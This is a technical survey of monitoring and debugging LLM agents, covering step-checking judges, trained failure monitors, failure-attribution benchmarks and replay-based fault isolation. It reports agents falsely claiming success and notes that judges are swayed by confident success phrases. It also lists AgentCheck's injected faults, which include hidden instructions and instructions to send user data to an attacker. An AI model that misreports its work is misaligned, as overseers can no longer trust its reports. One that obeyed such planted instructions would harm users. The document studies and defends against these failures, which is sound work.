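A judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's reply can't detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated support desk with a written procedure for refunds. The test set contained 100 correct runs and 300 copies, each with one injected fault, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check.

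| Monitor | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reading the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, checking each step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking each step | 99.0% | 100% |
| Eight rules in code | 66.7% | 0% |

Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that read only the reply had the same input for a faulty run as for the matching clean run. It flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the clean runs exactly as often, so it detected none of these faults.

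When Mohammadi had the same model check each step, it caught all 200 faults of these types. When it checked the reply, it caught only 18% of the promises that Mohammadi had added without support in the tool results, and most of these detections came from one of the four invented sentences. The smaller Llama model flagged every clean run, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell faulty runs from clean ones. Taking a majority vote over three answers from the larger model did not measurably improve the results.

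The rules missed every run in which the agent used the wrong tool, because none of them required a particular order of calls. Mohammadi later added a rule that did. It caught all 50 of these faults and flagged no clean runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had accepted. Testing on clean runs from one fixed script can therefore miss false alarms that appear when an agent does the task its own way.

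### Judges and false claims of success

Advani gave judges the harder task of deciding whether customer-service agents had done what they claimed. No combination of the five judge models and five prompts reached an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. Phrases that asserted success raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 points whether or not the agent had succeeded.

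Judges still performed poorly without the confident language. In a second benchmark, where they saw only a list of calls to apps such as email and payment services, the best AUROC was 0.54. The judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences as successful, including some that only read data and changed nothing.

These results don't necessarily contradict Mohammadi's. A refund run on the support desk had at most a few steps, and the judge could compare each one with a short procedure. Advani's judges had to infer the final state of a database from a conversation, and the failures were the agents' own mistakes, not deliberate edits to a correct script. Both studies used judges from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. If the harness can query the database directly, a judge doesn't have to infer its final state.

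### What a judge costs

A judge that checks every action also slows the agent down. *StateMirror* (2026), which looks for invented tool calls by coding agents, measured median delays of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds per action for model judges. The judges used between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action. The study's own check, which inspects the agent's workspace with code, had a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds.

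In *MCAIR* (2026), GPT-4o-mini used an average of 4,960 tokens to judge a full trace, compared with 1,160 to judge the final answer alone. Judges took about one to three seconds per run. A small classifier that read the agent model's internal states took less than 0.2 milliseconds, but a firm that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't access those states.

### Learning from past failures

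A firm with records of both failed and healthy runs can train a monitor to tell them apart. Advani trained a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On customer-service tasks it hadn't trained on, it separated false claims of success from real successes with an AUROC of 0.83. A similar classifier reached 0.95 on the sequences of app calls. For the same number of alarms, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

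Advani labelled the customer-service failures by matching phrases in the closing message, which the classifier also read, so the result could be circular. But hiding the 30 main phrases or removing the closing message hardly changed it. The labels for the app calls didn't depend on the agent's wording.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to warn of failure before a run ends. They used complete runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. To train a version that warns three steps ahead, they marked the last four steps of every failed run as dangerous and all other steps as safe. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and updates the estimated risk after each one. A language model helps write the code that parses each log format, but the monitor doesn't call one while the agent runs.

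They set the threshold to flag about 10% of successful runs and tested the monitor on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Recorded runs | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average share of the run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 6,047 | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 10,832 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 10,951 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
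| TerminalBench (command line) | 34,397 | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

These figures are for the version that predicts failure three steps ahead. A version that predicts failure at any later point gave much earlier warnings, with 40 to 62% of the run left on average, and caught 66 to 88% of failures. Averaged over all versions, the detection rate ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench.

A monitor with a high detection rate can still raise its alarms late. On three of the benchmarks, a basic statistical method trained only on successful runs caught every failure, but its alarms came with just 4 to 8% of the run left, which is often too late to prevent anything.

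### The limits of labelled runs

Every task in PrefixGuard's test set also appeared in its training set, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how PrefixGuard performs on new tasks or agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), whose method also trains on the outcomes of past runs, warns that a new domain or agent may require refitting. Training on labelled failures therefore doesn't remove the need for recalibration.

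Outcome labels also miss some failures. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules from the store's policies and found violations in 21, such as an action on an order whose status no longer allowed it. A monitor trained on these labels learns to treat such runs as successful.

The value of tracking the order of steps is less clear. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that averaging the steps in a run hid the abnormal ones from detectors trained without failure labels. But in 15 of PrefixGuard's 24 test settings, which used outcome labels, a simpler network that averaged the steps did at least as well as the one that read them in order.

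### A small model trained as a judge

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge each step. They collected 2,272 runs from mathematics, coding and research tasks, about half of them healthy and half failed. They trained the model on 1,940 runs and kept the other 332 for testing. Each failed run had a label identifying the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

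The first of two training stages trained the model on pairs of partial runs that differed only in the decisive step, teaching it to let the shorter run continue and raise an alarm on the longer one. The second stage rewarded it for identifying the right step and the agent responsible.

The small trained judge flagged 4 of 169 healthy runs, or 2.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, flagged 43.2%. The small judge identified the exact decisive step in 59.5% of failed runs, compared with 54.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a combined measure that also penalises alarms at the wrong step, the small judge scored 66.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.6. The small judge scored only 48.7 on the research tasks, which involve the most varied tool use.

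The false-alarm rate may be higher than 2.4% in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues removed every run with a tool error from the healthy set, even if the agent had recovered. Real agents often recover from errors, and these runs seem likely to trigger false alarms. Three of the four false alarms involved an agent that had made a mistake while checking an answer and then corrected it.

| Monitor | Training data | Cost per step | Detection | False alarms |
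|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, Dubey | Healthy runs from the same deployment | Under 1 ms | 54% | 17% |
| PrefixGuard, Huang and colleagues | Thousands of runs labelled by outcome | No model call | 56–93%, by benchmark | Roughly 7–13% |
| Small trained judge, Zhang and colleagues | 1,940 runs, with the decisive step marked in failures | 1.03 seconds on a data-centre chip | 59.5%, exact step only | 2.4% |
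| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Zhang and colleagues | None for this task | 25.77 seconds and about 0.3 cents | 54.0%, exact step only | 43.2% |

The detection rates come from different tasks and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. The delays are easier to compare. For a run of 20 steps, the small judge would add about 21 seconds and DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than eight minutes.

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that it predicted failures far less accurately than PrefixGuard. But their test measured how well a judge predicted failure within the next three steps, so a judge would have scored worse for flagging a fatal mistake ten steps before the end.

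### Which failures each kind of monitor sees

PrefixGuard and the small trained judge have no separate results for each type of failure, so the table covers the other three kinds of monitor. A dash means the study gives no figure for that combination.

| Failure | Monitor trained on healthy runs | Deterministic checks | Model judge | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% | 44%, from the result's shape | – | Dubey |
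| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets | None, from the result's shape | 21 of 21 | Dubey |
| Corrupted context | All, in one set of runs | 46%, from the result's shape | 18% | Dubey |
| Wrong document | 0–20% | None, from the result's shape | – | Dubey |
| Run stops without an answer | Missed | 7 of 7 | – | Dubey |
| Arithmetic error in a total | – | 36 of 36 | – | Dubey |
| Fabricated figure | 1 of 3 | 26 of 26, in runs designed to provoke fabrication | – | Dubey |
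| Refund without an eligibility check | – | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 if it checks each step | Mohammadi |
| Invented promise in the reply | – | 0 of 50 | 18% if it checks each step | Mohammadi |
| False claim of success | – | – | Weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.65 | Advani |

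## Tracing a failure to the step that caused it

A monitor usually raises an alarm when a failure becomes visible, which may be several steps after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the firm paid Harlow Print's March invoice on 20 March. In early April, an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay the invoice if the firm hasn't already.

1. The agent calls `read_inbox` and finds invoice 2207, for €1,240.
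2. It calls `get_transactions` for transactions since 1 April, although it should have asked for those since 1 March.
3. The tool returns four rows, none of them for Harlow Print.
4. The agent calls `send_money` and pays the invoice a second time.
5. It tells the employee that it has paid the invoice.

A check for exactly one matching payment fails after step 4, but the mistake was the start date in step 2. The agent had good reason to pay, given the rows it had. A developer who examines only the `send_money` call won't find the mistake.

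Later steps can also look worse than the step that caused them. A wrong date looks like a small slip, for example, but it can cause a double payment, which looks serious. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this problem "downstream contamination". A method that scores each step separately tends to pick the later steps instead of the cause, because they inherit the earlier mistake.

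### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers call the search for the cause failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define its target, the decisive step, by a counterfactual test. Take a failed run, replace the action at one step with a correct one, and ask whether the run would then have succeeded. If several steps pass the test, the earliest is the decisive one. Let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the failed run with step *t* corrected. Then

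*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

If step 2 had used a start date of 1 March, `get_transactions` would have returned the earlier payment and the agent would have had no reason to pay again. Holding back the payment at step 4 would also have prevented the failure, but step 2 came earlier.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

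*t*\* = min { *t* : every possible continuation of *τ*₁…*τ*ₜ fails }

They add the rule that if a later component is responsible for catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses it.

The two definitions can identify different steps. Suppose the firm adds a verifier, a second model that must look up every invoice number in the list of paid invoices before a payment goes out. In this run, the verifier approves the payment without looking up the invoice number.

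| Step | Would correcting it have saved the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for transactions since 1 April | Yes | Yes, because the verifier should find the earlier payment |
| The verifier approves the payment without looking | Yes | No, because no later component has to check |
| `send_money` pays the invoice again | Yes | No |

The counterfactual test identifies the wrong start date as the cause, and the inevitability test identifies the verifier's approval. Without the rule about responsibility, the inevitability test would identify the payment, since the agent might still not have made it. A developer would probably want to fix both the date and the verifier, but a benchmark accepts only one answer.

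Zhang and colleagues' wording also has a loophole, because it assumes that the actions after the corrected step are corrected too. Taken literally, this lets a harmless early mistake count as the cause of the failure, since correcting it and everything after it also produces a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the run continue without further corrections.

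Other benchmarks have different targets. According to *DCFA* (2026), the target in AgentErrorBench is mistakes that set off a chain of faulty reasoning, and in TRAIL it is every error in a run. Their scores are therefore not comparable with scores for finding the decisive step.

### Asking a model to find the step

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test set, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents share a task, such as answering a question that requires web searches. Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, produced 58 of the runs, and teams of agents assembled by a program produced the other 126. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

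The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same answers in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake until one step was left. The table averages the results for the two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
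|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that caused the failure, but did worse than chance at finding the step. The best step accuracy, 14.2%, was less than three percentage points above chance. The automatically assembled teams had logs of at most ten steps, so a random guess is right fairly often. On Magentic-One's longer logs, the best step accuracy was 8.8%.

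Reading step by step becomes less reliable as logs get longer, because the judge stops at its first false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it would reach a mistake at step 20 in only 38% of runs. Zhang and colleagues found that this method's performance fell especially sharply on longer logs. In runs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

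An approximate location is easier to find than the exact step. In 43.1% of runs in the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the one that caused the failure. That could help someone reading a log of 100 steps, but it would help little with a log of ten.

A newer judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on another set of failures, AgentErrata. A single judge found the step that caused the failure in 1.98 to 3.63% of cases. AgentScope, a system that divides the diagnosis into stages and weighs competing explanations at the end, found it in 28.38 to 31.35%.

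### What a complete trace adds

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from such a log, so they built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that also records each step's input, the tool logs, the agents' settings and the system's code. The runs come from Magentic-One, automatically assembled teams, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software.

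They removed parts of this information to measure its value. The judge was a GPT-4o agent that could open any step of the trace and had the task's correct answer or test results.

| What the judge could read | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or code | 57% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy, a relative increase from about 17% to 30%. Even with all the available information, the judge missed the right step in seven out of ten failures. With a complete trace but without the correct answer, its step accuracy was 26.1%.

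A log with OpenTelemetry's default settings would probably be less useful than the one in the bottom row of the table, because it omits the outputs as well as the inputs.

In Magentic-One runs, the judge was also better at finding late mistakes than early ones. It found 8% of the decisive steps that came early in the run, 19% of those in the middle and 52% of those that came late. Most of the decisive steps came early. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error often has no visible effect until a later action fails.

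### Following an error through the run

Liao and colleagues try to separate causes from consequences by modelling how an error spreads. Their method, EMFA, makes repeated calls to a language model. Applied to the double payment, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It derives the conditions for success from the employee's request alone, then finds the step where the failure became visible, here the final report of a payment.
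2. It turns the log into a graph that links each step to the later steps that used its information. The start date leads to the four rows, which lead to the payment.
3. It follows these links backwards from the visible failure and discards unrelated steps.
4. It moves forwards again and marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on, and where a step corrected it. The error enters with the start date, and the payment passes it on.
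5. It selects up to two candidate steps from this graph and up to two from any loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress.
6. It asks the model whether repairing each candidate would have prevented the failure.

The last stage is a judgement about a hypothetical repaired run. EMFA doesn't execute that run, so it can't confirm the answer in the way the next section describes.

EMFA found the decisive step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the others. When Liao and colleagues removed the candidates from the error graph, these figures fell to 1.7% and 13.5%. Asking the model to choose candidates directly from the log gave 19.0% and 29.4%. Following the error therefore seems to account for much of EMFA's improvement over simpler prompting.

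*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, also connects the steps in a graph and traces suspected errors to their sources and effects. Deng, Zheng and colleagues report better step accuracy than the other methods they tested, on Who&When and on the text part of its successor, Who&When Pro. Liao and colleagues didn't include DeFA in their comparison, so their results don't show which of the two methods is better.

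### Trained attribution models

A model can also learn from labelled failures to find the decisive step. Experts label too slowly to produce thousands of examples, so AgenTracer, which trains such a model, generated them automatically. It planted faults at known steps and replayed runs with changes to test which step was decisive.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version of that data, with 3,208 runs for training and 790 for testing. ASCon converts the text of each step into numbers and combines them with information from the neighbouring steps. It handles earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show its consequences. It also adds a summary of what the responsible agent did during the run. A final layer estimates the probability that each step is the faulty one, and ASCon selects the most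 probable.

ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of the 790 test runs, compared with 52.7% for StepFinder, another trained model, and 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model not trained for this task.

This advantage disappeared when Jiang and colleagues applied ASCon to Who&When without training it on that data. Its step accuracy fell to 20.1%, slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 22.3%. Choosing a step at random would score about 14% on those runs. But when DeepSeek-V4-Pro received ASCon's probabilities along with the log, its accuracy rose to 43.5%. These seem to have helped it narrow down the possible steps even where ASCon's own first choice was wrong.

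Other researchers use the internal states of a language model as it reads a failed run. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that these states only weakly separate decisive steps from the rest, and trained an extra network to make the difference clearer. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes a method that needs no step labels. It uses the model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps influenced each later one, then shifts suspicion from the later steps towards those earlier ones. Both methods require access to a model's internals, but this could be a separate model that the firm runs only for diagnosis.

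### Scores on the same 184 failures

Who&When allows a rough comparison between these approaches. The table also includes GraphTracer, a trained model that follows information between agents, and CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes and had the best earlier results. In the first seven rows, the overall figures are averages of the two groups of runs, weighted by size.

| Method | Magentic-One, 58 runs | Assembled teams, 126 runs | All 184 runs |
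|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 5.2% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 6.9% | 17.8% | 14.4% |
| AgenTracer | 20.7% | 37.3% | 32.1% |
| GraphTracer | 28.0% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% | 44.6% |
| ASCon | – | – | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | – | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | – | – | 43.5% |

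The first seven rows come from Liao and colleagues and the last three from Jiang and colleagues. Results have clearly improved since 2025, but small differences in the table mean little. For example, EMFA leads CHIEF by two of the 58 Magentic-One runs.

Some of the figures are also hard to verify. For methods without complete public code, Liao and colleagues used the published score if it was higher than the one they could reproduce. Jiang and colleagues measured AgenTracer at 26.6% on the same 184 runs, not 32.1%. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published results for either AgenTracer or GraphTracer.

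Researchers have been developing methods using the same small set of failures for more than a year, so some of the gains may not carry over to other logs. EMFA, for example, includes rules for recurring disputes about responsibility, such as whether to blame the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out. It also works best with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, possibly because its prompts suit that model particularly well. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 or GLM-4.7, it found at most 40.5% of the decisive steps in the assembled teams' runs.

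### A check at every boundary

Another approach is to check each component's work during the run. The first component to fail its check is probably where the fault entered, so nobody has to reconstruct the cause afterwards.

*VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) tested this approach on mathematics problems. A planning model divides each problem into subtasks, such as "subtract", with defined inputs and outputs. Each type of subtask has its own verifier, a small classifier that uses 26 measurements, including a model's ratings against criteria written by people, the agent's uncertainty, and the subtask's place in the plan.

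In one example, ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner eats 3 for breakfast. The agent that does the first subtraction reports 5 eggs left instead of 13, so the subtasks that depend on this number also fail. All the failed subtasks need attention, but the earliest failed check shows that the error began with the subtraction.

The verifiers were right about 88% of the time on average. The faulty subtask is identified only if every verifier up to and including that point is right. If their errors are independent, the chance is 60% for a fault at the fourth subtask and 28% for one at the tenth. Checks at boundaries therefore need very low false-alarm rates to locate faults in long runs.

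Checks that are too sensitive can mislead someone tracing a failure. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) applied fifteen checks to the model calls of CUGA, an IBM system with several agents. Some compare a call's input or output with its instructions, and others look for contradictions and gaps in the instructions. The paper reports detection rates of 64 to 88%, but many of the problems were harmless because the models worked around them. The component that starts every run was one of those the checks flagged often, so tracing a failure to the first failed check would often lead there, whatever the cause. Considering only critical failures, such as broken code or a missing required field, would give fewer false leads.

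Mulian and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful runs of the same task by a different model. In one task, the agent had to report how many days remained on a music subscription. A judge that saw only the failed run attributed the failure to the component that writes the final answer. When given both runs, it found that an earlier component had rounded the number incorrectly. Comparing runs gave a better explanation for 12 of 26 pairs and a similar one for the other 14. The researchers assessed the explanations by hand and did not measure how often either method found the right step.

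For the accounts assistant, much of this work could fall to the deterministic checks from earlier sections.

| Boundary | Check | Result in the double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before `get_transactions` | The dates cover the month of the invoice | Fails |
| After `get_transactions` | The result matches the schema | Passes |
| Before `send_money` | The payee is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit | Passes |
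| After `send_money` | Exactly one matching payment exists | Fails |

Here, the first failed check identifies the step that caused the failure. Without a check on the dates, the first failed check would come after `send_money`, and the developer would see the symptom and still have to find its cause.

### Several causes, or a cause outside the run

The counterfactual test can miss the cause when a failure has more than one. Suppose the agent asks for the wrong dates, and the bank's server also has a fault that removes Harlow Print's payments from every result. Correcting either fault alone doesn't prevent the double payment, because the other still hides the earlier payment from the agent. Holding back the second payment does prevent it, so the test identifies the `send_money` call as the cause, when it is only a symptom of the two faults.

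Sometimes the assistant's instructions cause a failure, rather than any one step. If they tell it to search only the current month, it will keep using the wrong start date until someone changes them. AgentFixer's checks on instructions could find such a fault, but a benchmark that accepts only a step number can't record it.

The cause can also be missing from the log, as when a server silently removes a row from a result. Benchmarks also number steps differently. Chen and colleagues note that Who&When splits Magentic-One's choice of the next agent into several steps, whereas they count each model call as one step. The same failure could therefore have a different step number in each benchmark, and a method's chance of identifying the exact step depends partly on how steps are counted.

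The scores measure agreement with human labels, which may themselves be wrong. The three experts who labelled Who&When were uncertain about 15 to 30% of their own labels and settled these cases by discussion. Chen and colleagues report agreement before discussion of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But they also divided the runs among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs were labelled independently by more than one person.

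Disagreement was greater in VeriLA's largest set of problems, where three crowd workers judged each subtask and their agreement was only 0.41 on a similar scale. Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 of 1,975 subtasks on which all three workers agreed, so the verifiers' accuracy may not hold for the half on which they disagreed.

### From a team of agents to one agent with many tools

Most of these scores come from teams of agents, whereas the accounts assistant is a single agent with several tool servers. The 53.5% accuracy for finding the responsible agent therefore has no direct equivalent there. It is more useful to find out whether the model, the harness or one of the servers caused the failure.

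Each Who&When label names the agent that acted at the decisive step, and tool servers are not among the candidates. A method could therefore score well without being able to tell apart an agent that misread a bank statement and one that received a wrong statement.

The 44 failed SWE-Agent runs in TraceElephant are a closer match. Chen and colleagues treat the single agent's planning, coordination and tool use as separate components. Their judge identified the right component in 63.6% of these failures and the right step in 29.6%, about the same as for the teams. This suggests that the step is hard to locate in single-agent runs too, although 44 runs from one software-repair system are weak evidence about an assistant that pays invoices.

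A firm might still learn something from many uncertain attributions taken together. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the Magentic-One agent responsible for the most failures, even though they were usually wrong about the step. A firm could count how often failures seem to start with calls to each tool server and investigate the server with the highest count first. But a method that always picked the web-browsing agent would also have been right about which agent caused the most failures, so the firm should check its attributions against failures whose cause it already knows.

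## Finding the faulty component by re-running the task

A developer reading a log may suspect that a particular component caused a failure, but can't confirm it from the log alone. The developer can test this by running the task again with one thing changed and seeing whether the failure disappears.

Simply starting the task again is a poor test because several things change at once. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for turning agent failures into repeatable tests, points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its word choices non-random. The tools may also return different data because the world has changed since the failure. If the accounts assistant reports a wrong total on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, the developer doesn't know whether the bank's server recovered or the model happened to produce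 a correct output the second time.

### Record and replay

To keep the tools constant, the harness stores every tool result during the original run, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position. In a replay, the agent does the task again, but the harness responds to its calls with the stored results. The developer can then change a single result, the model or the instructions, and keep everything else the same.

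*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a version that also replays the model's recorded outputs, up to a chosen step. It returns a recorded result only if the new call matches the recorded one in position and content. The developer's change takes effect at the chosen step, and the run is live from there. *Chronicle* lets the developer choose which parts run new code and which are replayed from the record. When everything was replayed from the record, it reproduced each of six failures identically 20 times. No model ran in those replays, so they show that the recordings were complete, but not that a model would repeat its mistake.

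A replay needs the tool results, which a log with OpenTelemetry's default settings doesn't contain. It also needs a rule for calls that aren't in the record, because the agent may ask for different dates or pay a different amount once the developer corrects one result. *AgentCheck* sends such calls to the real server, which is dangerous when the call is a payment rather than a lookup.

### Separating the model, the harness, the network and the tool server

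Each component leaves different evidence, and a different replay tests it.

| Component | Evidence in the logs | Change to make in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | The server sent a wrong or incomplete result, and the harness received the same one | Substitute a result known to be correct |
| Network | The server logged a reply that reached the harness late or not at all | Replace the timeout with the reply from the server's log |
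| Harness | The model received a different text from the one the server sent, or the server received a different call from the one the model wrote | Give the model the full result directly, or use another harness |
| Model | The model received correct and complete data and still gave a wrong answer | Keep the recorded results and use another model |

Connections to remote servers normally use encryption that detects altered data, so a network fault usually shows up as a delay or a lost reply. A wrong number in a well-formed result is more likely to come from the server, although a cache between the harness and the server can also cause one by returning an old reply.

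*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls the last test in the table "mock replay" and suggests running it on a batch of past cases before switching to a new model. Success with another model doesn't prove that the harness is sound, since a stronger model may succeed despite a confusing harness. The developer should therefore also re-run the task with the same model in a different harness. In Gurram's tests, changing the harness made one model call its tools far more often.

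### A wrong total

Suppose an employee asks how much the firm has paid Harlow Print this year. The right answer is €3,335, from three payments, but the agent reports €2,220, which leaves out the last one. The developer downloads a bank statement and uses it to build a correct `get_transactions` result with all the rows.

1. The developer replays the run with the recorded result. The wrong total should return. If it doesn't, the failure depended on chance or on something outside the record.
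2. The developer replays the run with the correct result. If the agent now reports €3,335, the recorded result was at fault, which points to the server. If it still reports €2,220, the fault is in the model or the harness.
3. If the evidence points to the server, the developer sends it the same request directly and compares the reply with the recorded one. Otherwise, the developer reads the text that the harness gave the model. If the third payment is missing from that text, the harness removed it. If all three payments are there, the model made the mistake.

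The substituted result has to be correct for the call the agent made, even though that call may differ from what the employee asked for. If the agent requested transactions only up to the end of February, the server was right to leave out a payment from March. If the developer substituted a full year's transactions, the failure would disappear in step 2, and the developer would blame the server for the model's mistake.

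One replay of each kind is not enough, because the model's output varies. If the model gets the total wrong in a share *q* of runs whatever the server returns, the chance that *n* replays all succeed by luck is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 30%, a single replay succeeds by luck 70% of the time. The developer needs nine successes in a row to bring the chance that they were all luck below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The developer also needs to repeat the unchanged run to establish how often it fails. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the ReplayRCA method does this by comparing each changed action with a repeat of the original, which serves as a placebo.

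These repetitions become expensive when a developer tests every step of a long run. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) presents a method that uses the trace to predict which steps would matter in a replay. On types of trace the method hadn't been trained on, its top five suggestions covered 93% of those steps. It doesn't yet handle replays whose outcomes vary by chance.

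### Payments and vanished faults

A replay must never send real money, so for a recorded call to `send_money`, the harness can return the original payment number and the status "completed". If the agent pays a different amount in the replay, the recording has no matching result, and the harness has to stop the run or use a simulated bank. Recording can also be unsafe. The first run in *AgentCheck* makes real tool calls, so the paper recommends live comparisons only on servers that are read-only or isolated from real systems.

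The fault may also have disappeared by the time anyone investigates. If the bank has restarted its server, a live re-run succeeds, and the developer may wrongly credit the change they were testing. If the bad result was recorded, the developer can still test how the model and harness respond to it. Finding the bug inside the server requires the server's logs or code, which an outside firm may not have.

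### Which faults occur in real MCP servers

Two 2026 studies sorted real bug reports from MCP servers, which helps a developer decide where to look first. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 407 closed reports from projects that use MCP's Python SDK and gave them 419 labels, based on where the fault arose or where developers mainly fixed it.

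| Location of the fault | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 31.7% |
| Between the server and the host | 120 | 28.6% |
| The server's setup and environment | 115 | 27.4% |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9% |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3% |

The same symptom can belong in several rows. A missing software package is a setup fault if the server can't start, a tool fault if only one tool fails to load, and a host fault if the host launched the server in the wrong environment. Faults in the second row are often slow to diagnose because the developer needs each user's launch command, configuration and logs.

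*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 reports by what went wrong at runtime. Three categories make up 58% of the total: tools (192 faults), data and schemas (147), and state and configuration (143). The other eight categories include security, timeouts and message transport. One server silently returned nothing for addresses written with underscores, although the matching content existed. Some servers also reported success after a tool had failed.

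In a survey of 55 developers, 73% had encountered faults in running a tool and 67% in passing on its result. The paper also says that developers had experienced 20 of its 27 fault subcategories on average, but in its table an average of 44% of developers had experienced each subcategory, which is about 12 subcategories per developer. The 20 is probably out of the 45 items in the original questionnaire.

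Neither set of counts shows how common each fault is in deployed systems. Owotogbe and colleagues chose the 200 projects with the most bug reports, and those reports omit faults that nobody noticed. They collected the data in September 2025, before MCP dropped sessions, so some of the session faults may no longer apply. They also excluded clients and hosts, so the closest available count of client faults is the host row in the table above, which comes from reports filed with server projects.

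### Injecting faults with AgentCheck

A developer can also use replay before anything has gone wrong, to test how the agent responds when a good result is altered. *AgentCheck* runs the agent up to three times. The first run records the real tool results. The second replays them with one altered, and AgentCheck marks the step where the two runs diverge. In an optional third run, the developer adds a possible fix and repeats the same fault.

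| Type of fault | The four versions |
|---|---|
| Failed or changed call | Timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed or missing field |
| Bad data without an error | Out-of-date value, contradiction between two tools, answer to a different question, empty result |
| Hostile content | Hidden instruction in a result, hidden instruction in a tool's description, invented fact, instruction to send user data to an attacker |

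Code determines whether the agent passes, for example by checking whether it repeated a false value or contacted the attacker's address. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, adds descriptions such as "recovered", but these don't affect the score. When the researchers repeated 36 of the 120 scenarios with the same recorded results, every pass or fail verdict stayed the same.

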